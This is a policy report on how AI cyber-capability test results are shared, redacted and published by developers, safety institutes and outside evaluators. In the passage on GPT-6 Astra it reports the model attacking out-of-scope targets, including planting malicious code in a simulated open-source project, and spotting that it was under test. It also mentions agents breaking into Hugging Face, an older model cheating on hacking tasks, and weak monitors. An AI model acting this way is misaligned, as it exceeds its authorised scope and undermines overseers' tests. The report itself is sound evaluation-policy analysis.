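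Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten institutes receive an attack log and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Sending the log to only one institute would lower that chance to 2%, but nine governments would go without it. The risk is probably worth taking for a short warning that every country can act on, but much harder to justify for a log that only a few specialists would use.

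Ownership also limits what institutes can share. A developer that lets AISI test an unreleased model may not have agreed to let AISI share the results, and intelligence agencies usually control who else sees their information. Export rules can also stop researchers from sending sensitive details abroad even when officials want the details shared, as the H5N1 dispute showed. An institute would benefit from settling these questions in its access agreements before it has something urgent to send.

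Governments also have reason to be cautious because many of them carry out cyberattacks. If a method makes a model better at attacking a simulated power station, one ally might use it to defend its own grid and another might use it to attack another country's. ISED sensibly requires recipients to have a legitimate need to know, but a sender can't easily check what a foreign government does with a file.

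Sharing test materials also has a scientific drawback. If every institute uses the same range, a mistake such as Zero Energy's router error will affect all their results, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should. Institutes could reduce this problem by exchanging results and general methods while building some tests separately.

Kimi K3 was an easy case for AISI and CAISI to cooperate on because its weights were about to become public. They had few company secrets to protect and a strong reason to warn people quickly. A joint report on an unreleased American model would require more permissions and could reveal more about what each government knows.

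### Warning the public and protecting national security

State evaluators can turn test results into a public warning faster than most companies could. According to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, British ministers issued an open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026 that cited tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced eight days earlier. A minister's letter can also reach company directors who would never read a technical report.

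Security agencies can help make the tests better. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy and, according to Diario TI, found no complete route to the target. Its staff know what real intruders do, so their failure to find a route made the models' success more informative. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also breaks into other countries' systems. An official who knows that a hostile state is using a particular technique may have to leave it out of a public report to avoid revealing how Britain found out.

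The conflict is sharpest over newly discovered flaws. The British and American governments both have procedures for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used industrial controller during a government test, the evaluator's public role is a reason to tell the manufacturer, but an intelligence agency might want to use the flaw. It is unclear how AISI or CAISI would handle such a case. They could reassure utilities by promising to report any flaw in equipment used for essential services, with narrow, published exceptions.

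AISI also depends on companies that it may need to criticise. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro, October 2026) reported that AISI had again received access to major American models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that other countries develop much of the technology Britain relies on, and said the government would legislate where necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that his announcement placed no obligation on developers.

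There is little sign that this dependence has silenced AISI. Its reports on powerful models are weak evidence of independence, because a developer may welcome a finding that its model is the best at a difficult task. The August incident report is better evidence, because it linked Anthropic and OpenAI by name to behaviour that neither company would want publicised. But outsiders can't see what AISI leaves out to keep its access, or whether companies ask for changes before it publishes.

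AISI said in December that it expected to test other laboratories' frontier models. Until it does, the Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. Readers might wrongly conclude that other companies' newest models are less capable, when AISI may not have tested them yet. If a company refuses to give AISI access, AISI could say so publicly without revealing anything about the model.

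## What must developers disclose, and can they stop outside testers from publishing?

AISI can't force a company to hand over an unreleased model, so the first public account of a new model's cyber abilities often comes from its developer. Laws in the European Union and some American states now require developers to publish part of what they find. Outside testers can add to that account, but they need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer may set conditions on what they publish.

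### OpenAI's three accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described Astra's cyber abilities in three documents published over three days. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the model had reached the Critical level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy in which the company sets its own danger thresholds. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only the goal. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* followed on 3 September.

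The achievements listed at the start of the announcement include a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to the card, the test covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component. For each one, the model receives a short description, the patch that fixed the flaw and debugging tools. It has five attempts and gets full credit if any of them succeeds completely. OpenAI warns in the card that Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra scored 39%, compared with 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives these lower figures much further down.

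The card also reports a mistake in one of OpenAI's most impressive tests. The company's experts gave Astra the goal of breaking out of a widely used browser, supervised it for safety and offered no ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Disclosing the mistake lets readers see that these protections only delayed Astra.

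OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, their detailed configurations and the attack methods, because users might not yet have patches. It says it has reported the flaws to the maintainers. The card also summarizes a longer internal report on Astra's safeguards, which includes details that could help attackers. These are good reasons to withhold information. But OpenAI's leaders used the full report to decide that Astra was safe to release, so the public has to judge that decision with less evidence than the leaders had.

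A larger gap for infrastructure operators is that the card's chapter on cyber capabilities describes no test on industrial equipment. Yet the card lists disruption of industrial control systems and other operational technology among the catastrophes that its safeguards must prevent. OpenAI may not have run such a test, or may have run one and withheld the result. A water utility can learn from the card that Astra is very good at attacking browsers, but not whether it can operate a pump controller.

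### What the launch announcement left out

In the announcement, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows its users' intentions. As evidence, it cites a test in which models were given very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a system outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated this way in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

An independent test in the system card was less reassuring. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the assignment. For example, it created fake identities and tried to get malicious code accepted into a simulated open-source project. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

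These results are consistent with OpenAI's, since a model can leave one kind of forbidden target alone and attack another. But, as Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the announcement omits independent findings that undercut its portrayal of the model as much better behaved. The card opens with the seven "most important things to know" about the launch's safety, and they don't include AISI's finding.

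In AISI's test, Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. If Astra attacked only because of that suspicion, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do on a working network. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

The card also gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's test, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra behaved better or worse there than the older model. The announcement makes that comparison using OpenAI's own test.

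Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found that Astra rarely deceived anyone in its tests. But Apollo had only three days, and Astra often identified the situation as a test in its reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of deception were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. The announcement doesn't mention this work either.

To its credit, OpenAI published both testers' findings in its own card, where journalists could find them within days. It also keeps a public record of changes to the card. On 9 September, it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that Astra is reliable in every setting. But many customers and reporters will have read only the announcement, not the whole card.

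In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that the model had reached the top of its existing cyber tests, so they could no longer track progress. It added that internal testing had shown signs of abilities it had expected to see only later, but gave little detail about them. Readers could tell that the scores understated the model's abilities, but not by how much or in what kind of attack. At the time, Anthropic's safety policy also had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold at least gives outsiders a definition to compare with the evidence, although OpenAI both wrote the definition and decided that Astra met it.

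### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The Code's list of these risks includes help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. A test showing that a model can plan attacks on power stations would therefore be clearly relevant.

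Under the Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each new model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The developer publishes a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out of the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but the Code does not require it to approve the summary before publication.

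The Code also requires independent outside evaluations in many cases, and calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. A developer could argue that a few days with an ordinary version of the model is enough, while an evaluator might want several weeks and a version without safeguards.

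California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, what they found and how outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These submissions are exempt from the state's public records law.

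SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that writes excellent attack plans for a criminal to carry out could fall outside the definition, and so could one that can shut off a single town's water. SB 53 may not require developers to report such findings, though they may report them anyway, as OpenAI did with many of Astra's results.

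A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but would first need some reason to suspect that a redaction was improper.

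New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, including its rules on published frameworks, reports and redactions. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers. Specialist staff there would be better able to question a suspicious redaction, but developers won't need their approval to publish.

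Illinois goes further on independent checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes two duties from the state's SB 315. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Starting in 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor may worry about losing next year's contract, as financial auditors sometimes do.

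The four sets of rules differ in who could see a result that a developer removed. Suppose a model takes over a simulated water plant in 3 of 10 attempts, and its developer removes this result from a public report on safety grounds. An EU official could read the result in the full version and ask why the public couldn't. Officials in California and New York would normally see only a notice that something was missing, though New York's might ask about it sooner. In Illinois, an auditor might see both versions, but only if the audit covered redactions.

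All these rules also depend on the developer's own testing. A company that never tests its model on industrial targets has no result to disclose or redact. It could comply with a publication rule while telling utilities nothing about the risk that concerns them most. To close this gap, the law would have to require certain tests or let others run them.

### How contracts and access limit what testers say

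An evaluator who wants to test a model before release, or without its safeguards, usually has to sign an agreement. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement among the legal protections for developers. An evaluator who leaked how a company's classifiers work could do real damage. But Charnock and colleagues also mention reputational damage if a model's worrying behaviour became public. A broadly worded confidentiality clause could protect a developer from embarrassment as easily as from attackers.

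In at least one public case, a developer had the power to approve an outside report. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. It did not say that OpenAI had removed any unfavourable finding, and the report included criticisms and caveats. Readers couldn't see what METR would have written without the review, but they could take the review into account because METR had disclosed it.

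A developer can also limit what evaluators conclude, without editing their reports, by restricting their time and access. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was newer and would have been a more useful comparison. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with so little time has to publish weaker conclusions.

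When a developer cooperates, an outside tester can add detail to what the developer discloses, as Irregular did with its assessment of Astra. Irregular worked with OpenAI and published its own account alongside the summary in the system card. According to both, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, the tests on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Irregular's account breaks the results down by difficulty.

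| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Irregular therefore predicted only roughly how hard the challenges would be for these models, which readers could not have seen from the total alone.

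Irregular also disclosed that Astra attacked a common browser's code engine with one of the browser's main protections switched off, so the flaw it found would not be enough to take over an ordinary computer. The card's summary of Irregular's work mentions attacks on browsers but omits this limitation. In this case, the outside tester's report made the model look less dangerous than the developer's did.

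Irregular praised OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security" but did not say whether OpenAI could ask for changes to the post or delay it. Irregular may have been completely free to publish what it wanted, but a security company that depends on developers for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whatever its contract says. A short statement of who reviewed the post and what they could change would have helped readers judge how independent it was.

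Testers who work without the developer's consent avoid this pressure, but usually get much weaker access. They have to wait until the model is on sale, and may be unable to tell whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because its safeguards stopped it. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved demonstrating an attack on a known flaw with ordinary access, and 92% through Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for approved cyber defenders. An independent tester with an ordinary account might therefore report in good faith that Astra could hardly do this work.

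Testers may also lose their accounts. OpenAI says it may restrict or ban accounts for repeated attempts to combine attacks or search for flaws on a large scale. Evaluators have to do this to measure a model's abilities, and an automated system can't easily tell them from criminals. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Even a mistaken ban may prevent an evaluator from finishing a study or checking its results.

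Testers of open-weight models don't have this problem. The most capable models are usually closed, which makes them the hardest to test independently.

### Protecting testers who act in good faith

In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for independent researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to provide a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that companies don't just pick the critics they prefer.

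The second promise probably matters more for cyber evaluations. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still close a researcher's account, and without access the researcher can't test the model.

If a company exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher from its safeguards, criminals planning to attack a power station could get an exemption too. Cyber evaluators should therefore expect stricter conditions than researchers who study topics such as political bias. They might have to register their identity, work on isolated systems and keep records for inspection. These conditions would mainly burden independent researchers with little money, the same people safe harbours are meant to help.

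The EU's Code of Practice contains a limited safe harbour for outside testers. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models already on the market or publishing what they find. To qualify, evaluators must meet several conditions, such as not creating a significant risk to public safety and following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

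Under that procedure, the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The Code's example is a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, or between a fifth and a third of the time that AISI thinks open-weight models need to catch up. That seems a reasonable delay to give a developer time to repair a safeguard.

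The exception is harder to judge, because a developer could say that almost any detailed finding about cyberattacks increases the risk. It would have a strong case for delaying publication of an attack log, but a weak one if the finding were only a success rate. The Code lets the developer make the first decision, even though the finding may embarrass it. An evaluator who disagrees could complain to the AI Office, but might wait rather than start a dispute with a company whose models it wants to test again.

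American state laws give outside testers less help. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, but not evaluators from other organisations. If a tester under a confidentiality agreement finds that a model can damage industrial equipment and the developer does nothing, the tester may need legal advice before warning a utility.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have recently promised to let some evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators have much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees do, and they usually work at the developer's offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was committing to this whether or not others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

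METR had already tried the idea twice. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had planned two days of work at its offices but agreed to extra visits, which brought the total to six days.

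The second investigation shows that an evaluator can work on site and still miss important evidence. Charnock and colleagues, who discuss both cases in their second paper, report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

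Access also doesn't settle who controls the report. Government inspectors have long worked inside American banks and nuclear power plants. Bank examination reports are confidential, while the nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports. Reports by an evaluator embedded at an AI developer could be handled either way. Government inspectors have legal powers that a private evaluator lacks. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their conclusions, but a developer could presumably end a voluntary arrangement for that reason.

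Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction affected the report's conclusions.

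That last recommendation would make redactions easier to trust. A reader who knows that a missing paragraph named a server can carry on with some confidence. If the evaluator says that a missing paragraph would change the conclusion, the reader knows to be much more careful, and so does any official who can demand the full text. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from either disclosure.

Amodei's and Altman's promises were about access, so the publication terms will depend on the agreements that evaluators sign. Evaluators would do best to negotiate these terms before they find anything. A developer can agree fairly easily to limits on its right to redact when nobody knows whose findings those limits will affect, but after a bad result, both sides will know exactly how each rule would hurt them.

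The recent proposals and pilots have concentrated on how developers control AI agents inside their own companies, so even under good terms, embedded evaluators may not test whether a model can attack infrastructure. But they could check whether the developer had run such a test and left the result out of its system card, which outsiders can't currently do for Astra.

### Who should decide?

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a commercial model will take over a simulated water plant if the user gets around one of its safeguards. The evaluator wants to publish, the developer asks it to wait, and a government agency asks it not to mention water plants. Each of the three may have information that the others lack.

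The developer knows the safeguards best. It can tell whether the bypass works on its other products, how many users have tried it and how long a repair will take. It may also be able to show that the evaluator made a mistake. But a public finding could drive away customers or bring regulation, so the developer has a reason to describe an embarrassing result as dangerous to publish. Developers can also publish too much. A frightening score on a hacking test can serve as an advertisement, and a company that has just restricted access to its new model may see little harm in describing the model's abilities in detail.

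The evaluator is usually the best judge of what the test showed. Because it has no product to protect, readers have more reason to trust its account of a failure than the developer's. But it may know little about who is attacking water plants or whether a small detail would complete an attacker's plan. Some evaluators may publish too much because attention can bring funding, clients or academic credit, while others may publish too little because they need the developer's permission for their next test.

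A government agency may know that a hostile group already has access to the type of controller in the simulation, which would be a strong reason to delay publishing a technical detail and warn the plants first. But the agency may be unable to explain this without revealing a source, so the evaluator has to take the request on trust. An agency may also want to avoid embarrassment over poor protection of public utilities, or to keep a weakness secret for its own use. Governments can also be too willing to publish, particularly about a rival country's models.

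If any one of the three had a complete veto, its bias would determine every decision. Requiring all three to agree would be worse, because each could stop publication and the public would learn only what suited all of them. If any of them could publish without the others' agreement, the least cautious party would decide.

It makes more sense to let each party make the decision it can make best. The evaluator should have the final say on whether to report the result and how to describe it. The developer should be able to correct errors and to delay details of a broken safeguard for a fixed period, such as the EU Code's 30 business days. The state should be able to ask for a longer delay on a specific detail because of a current threat, but it should have to explain the request to someone outside the agency who is cleared to see the evidence.

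Developers could object that an evaluator who publishes something unsafe by mistake can't take it back, whereas one who waits unnecessarily can still publish later. This is a good reason to let developers withhold technical details until the dispute is settled. It is a much weaker reason to delay the result itself, because utilities can't get back the months they would have spent preparing.

The hardest part is finding someone to settle those disputes. A court would be independent but probably too slow. A regulator such as the AI Office could act faster and already receives the developer's full report, though smaller countries and most American states have no equivalent. A panel of security specialists and infrastructure operators, chosen in advance by the evaluator and the developer, might be the most practical option for now. The panel would need to see the full finding and decide by a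 short deadline, and the evaluator would have to be free to publish if the panel missed that deadline.

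## How can a finding be reported without helping attackers?

A panel settling a dispute over publication can choose a partial release instead of full release or suppression. Evaluators have at least seven ways to release part of what they know, and they can combine them. Each keeps some information from attackers, but also makes the finding harder to check or delays it for people who could use it.

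### Ways to limit a report

The simplest way is to publish only totals and averages. An evaluator who reports that a model succeeded in 60% of attempts across twenty simulated plants doesn't reveal which plant was easiest to attack. But an average can hide the result that matters most to a defender. If the model nearly always beat one type of controller and rarely beat the others, owners of that controller couldn't learn this from the average.

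Averages can also reveal individual scores that an evaluator has withheld. Suppose an evaluator reports only that ten models averaged 50%, and a later report gives an average of 46% for nine of them. Any reader can work out that the tenth model scored 86%, because 10 × 50 − 9 × 46 = 86. Evaluators therefore have to check each new release against everything they have already published.

Redaction removes particular details from an otherwise complete report. Readers can judge a redaction better if the evaluator explains what kind of information is missing and why. For example, the evaluator could say that the report omits "commands sent to the controller, because the manufacturer has not fixed the flaw". Evaluators don't always do this. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that METR left some supporting context out of a 2026 report on several developers without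 marking each omission. Someone who finds a weak argument in that report can't tell whether the missing context would have strengthened it.

Delaying publication suits information that will become less dangerous, such as details of a flaw awaiting a patch. If the delay ends only after the patch is released, the manufacturer may never write one, and if it ends only on a set date, most plants may still be exposed then. An evaluator can set both, for example "six months after the patch, or 1 June 2028 at the latest". Findings go out of date during a delay, however, and a score for a model that its developer has since replaced is of little use to a utility.

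With advance notice, a developer can repair safeguards and an operator can disconnect equipment before a finding is published. The developer needs to know what the model did, while the operator needs to know which equipment is at risk and how to protect it. Sending both of them all of this information would make a leak more damaging without helping either one.

Private test sets hide the tasks from both attackers and developers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise used by MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities. Its general safety test has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can see what kind of question to expect, but outsiders can't check the private questions and find mistakes, as they were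 able to do with the public benchmark CVE-Bench.

Evaluators can also give full records to vetted reviewers. In the 2024 study that withheld its prompts, a reviewer with the logs could have found out whether GPT-4 copied its attacks from the web. The main drawback is that the records could leak. In their earlier paper on access to models, Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, records of who opened which files, and on-site reading rooms. As the H5N1 dispute showed, evaluators need to arrange reviewers' access before the test.

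### Proving later what an evaluator knew

The last method is a cryptographic commitment, which lets an evaluator prove in the future that it had a particular record today, without showing the record to anyone now. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two different files that give the same string. A commitment takes three steps:

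1. The evaluator joins its record to a long random number, runs both through a hash function such as SHA-3, and publishes the resulting string.
2. It keeps the record and the random number secret and unchanged, perhaps while a manufacturer writes a patch.
3. It publishes the record and the number. Anyone can run the same function on them and compare the result with the string published earlier. If the evaluator has altered even one comma, the strings won't match.

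In symbols, the published string is

c = H(r ‖ m)

where m is the record, r is the random number, ‖ means that the evaluator joins the two, and H is the hash function.

The random number stops people from guessing the record. Suppose the record contained only the name of one of 500 industrial controllers. Without the random number, an attacker could hash all 500 names and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

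A commitment proves that the record existed when the string appeared, provided that readers can trust the date, but not that the record is true. An evaluator could commit to ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the correct one. To rule this out, it should number its commitments and eventually account for all of them. If it expects to release parts of a report at different times, it needs a separate commitment for each part, because it can't open only part of a commitment.

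Anthropic appears to have used commitments for unpatched flaws when it published Carlini, Cheng and colleagues' *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* in April 2026. According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the company provided SHA-3 commitments for further flaws in the FreeBSD operating system that were still going through disclosure, and for attacks on them. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic could best confirm it by opening the commitments after the patches come out.

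Commitments suited Anthropic because outsiders could not check its claims about flaws it couldn't yet describe. When it announced Project Glasswing in April, Anthropic (2026) said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws. Once Anthropic reveals the finding behind a commitment, outsiders can confirm that it had the finding in April, but they would still have to examine the flaw to decide whether it was serious.

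### Three published schemes

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for research claims about AI safety. Evaluators can also apply it to a cyber evaluation.

| Level | What researchers release | Example from a test on a simulated water plant |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, testing software and overall results | The success rate and how testers calculated it |
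| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details, and a logged reason | A description of a run without the model's commands |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders | Complete logs, to a second laboratory |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for waiting now, and the material later | A flaw in a real controller, after a patch |

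The levels mix up two separate questions, who may see something and when. A log released to a second laboratory today and to the public in two years would belong to both L2 and L3. An evaluator would do better to answer both questions for each part of a report than to pick a single level.

Navaie's rules for deciding on a restriction may be more useful than the levels. A committee includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert. It must record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee publishes a short log entry with its members' names. Anyone can appeal, and at least half of the members hearing the appeal must be new. Navaie describes the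 code as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

For embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside an AI company, Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public reporting. The evaluator can publish nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. Publishing nothing protects the company's secrets best, but the public can't hold anyone to account. A bare statement can mislead the public more than silence, because readers may assume that the company passed. A summary gives the findings without enough evidence to check them, and a detailed report takes longer to prepare and contains more information that could leak.

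Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports, but they also discuss an "exit clause" that would let the company block publication of the findings, as long as the evaluator could disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the company would be most likely to use it after a bad result, so readers should be suspicious when an evaluator publishes only the purpose and dates.

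MLCommons publishes only part of the evidence from its benchmark, which measures how well eight open-weight models withstand jailbreaks, or prompts written to get around safeguards. Across all the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% with ordinary prompts to 19% with jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade for each model and the results for each type of harm, averaged across models. They withhold the prompts, the code and the names of the jailbreaks, and reserve the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers.

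When deciding what to release, MLCommons assumed that it could never take anything back, and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. It also consulted people who might use the results. Child-safety experts said that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so MLCommons expects to publish those results in future. Evaluators who test whether models can plan attacks on water plants could similarly ask water utilities which details they would act on.

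One condition for publication is statistical. MLCommons won't publish a model's score for a type of harm until it can give a margin of error, and its present method can't produce a reliable one. Each type has only 24 original prompts. If a model gave unsafe answers to 6 of 24 unrelated prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe answers would run from about 12% to 45%. A ranking based on such scores could, purely by chance, reveal a weak model to attackers or lead utilities to choose the wrong one.

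All three schemes favour giving the public the main result, an account of the method and its limitations, and a notice that some material has been withheld. They also favour letting someone independent of the developer see the sensitive evidence. Canada's guidance is similar. The schemes differ more on when to reconsider restrictions. Navaie requires a date or condition for reconsidering each one, while MLCommons plans to review its approach at its next release and expects some results to stay private.

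### A study that withheld its targets

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) describes tests on software flaws that were still unpatched, so the researchers had to decide how to report the tests. They asked AI models to attack or repair software in five environments. Some environments contained real flaws that the researchers had reported privately, and one was a variant they had built themselves.

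The researchers published anonymised results, the analysis scripts and a list of file hashes. They withheld the target software, the instructions for exploiting it, the patches and the raw logs. They listed the types of weakness only as numbered groups, because naming them could have helped someone find the flaws.

Readers can learn a good deal from a finding without knowing which programs the researchers used. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments, and higher at attack in the other three. In 92 of 524 tests (18%) run after a defending model had blocked the original attack, another attack succeeded. A software company can act on that result by testing its patches against several attacks.

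Readers can recalculate every number in the tables but can't rerun the tests. In one environment, the models averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repair may have been much harder there, or the researchers may have marked it more strictly, since the two tasks had different criteria. Outsiders would need the private scoring rules to find out. Heldt and colleagues accept that their restrictions limit independent replication and invite other researchers to apply for controlled access.

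They also compared the results with those for 209 flaws that were already public, which other researchers can study. This is a sensible way to make a partly secret study easier to check, though the public flaws may have been easier or more familiar to the models.

The researchers kept the details secret so that attackers couldn't use them and future models couldn't learn the answers from them. Publishing the details will be much less dangerous once users have installed patches for the flaws, but the researchers may want to keep the tasks private for longer so that they still work as a test. Evaluators should state the two reasons separately. Otherwise, a temporary security restriction can become a permanent restriction on test questions.

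### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator switches off a commercial model's safeguards and tests it on a simulated water plant. The model produces valid attack plans in 70 of 100 attempts, and one attempt also reveals a previously unknown flaw in a real controller that the simulation copied. The evaluator must then decide how to handle each of the six parts of its report.

Evaluators can first send each part of the finding to those who can use it to fix something. They send details of the flaw to the controller's manufacturer, the result and logs to the model's developer, and the result and the model's name to a national agency. They then have to judge whether also publishing a part would do more good than harm.

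The evaluator estimates the damage to water utilities over the next year that publication would add and prevent. All of the numbers here are invented assumptions. For the headline result, it assumes that publication would inspire one to five extra attacks, that 5% would succeed, and that each success would cost $200,000:

harm added = 1 to 5 attacks × 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 to $50,000

It also assumes that 50 to 150 utilities would respond by disconnecting an exposed controller, and that each would otherwise have had a 1% to 2% chance of a successful attack:

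harm prevented = 50 to 150 utilities × 1% to 2% × $200,000 = $100,000 to $600,000

Even if the highest estimate of harm added and the lowest estimate of harm prevented are both right, publication prevents $50,000 more damage than it causes. The table gives similar assumptions for the other parts, in thousands of dollars. The low end of the net benefit is the lowest harm prevented minus the highest harm added, and the high end is the highest harm prevented minus the lowest harm added.

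| Part of the report | Harm added | Harm prevented | Net benefit of publishing now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 10 to 50 | 100 to 600 | +50 to +590 | Publish now |
| Model identity | 20 to 200 | 30 to 150 | −170 to +130 | Publish later |
| Test conditions | 5 to 20 | 40 to 150 | +20 to +145 | Publish now |
| Test materials | 50 to 400 | 5 to 40 | −395 to −10 | Share with a second laboratory |
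| Run records | 200 to 2,000 | 10 to 100 | −1,990 to −100 | Share with the developer and two reviewers |
| Discovered flaw | 500 to 5,000 | 20 to 200 | −4,980 to −300 | Tell the manufacturer now, publish after a patch |

Naming the model is the only close decision, because the estimated range of its net benefit includes zero. The evaluator could try to improve its estimates, but waiting may be easier. If the developer uses the logs to train its classifiers to recognise such requests, attackers will gain less from knowing the name. Suppose six weeks of this work reduces the added harm to between $5,000 and $25,000. The net benefit would then be between $5,000 and $145,000, so the evaluator could publish the name.

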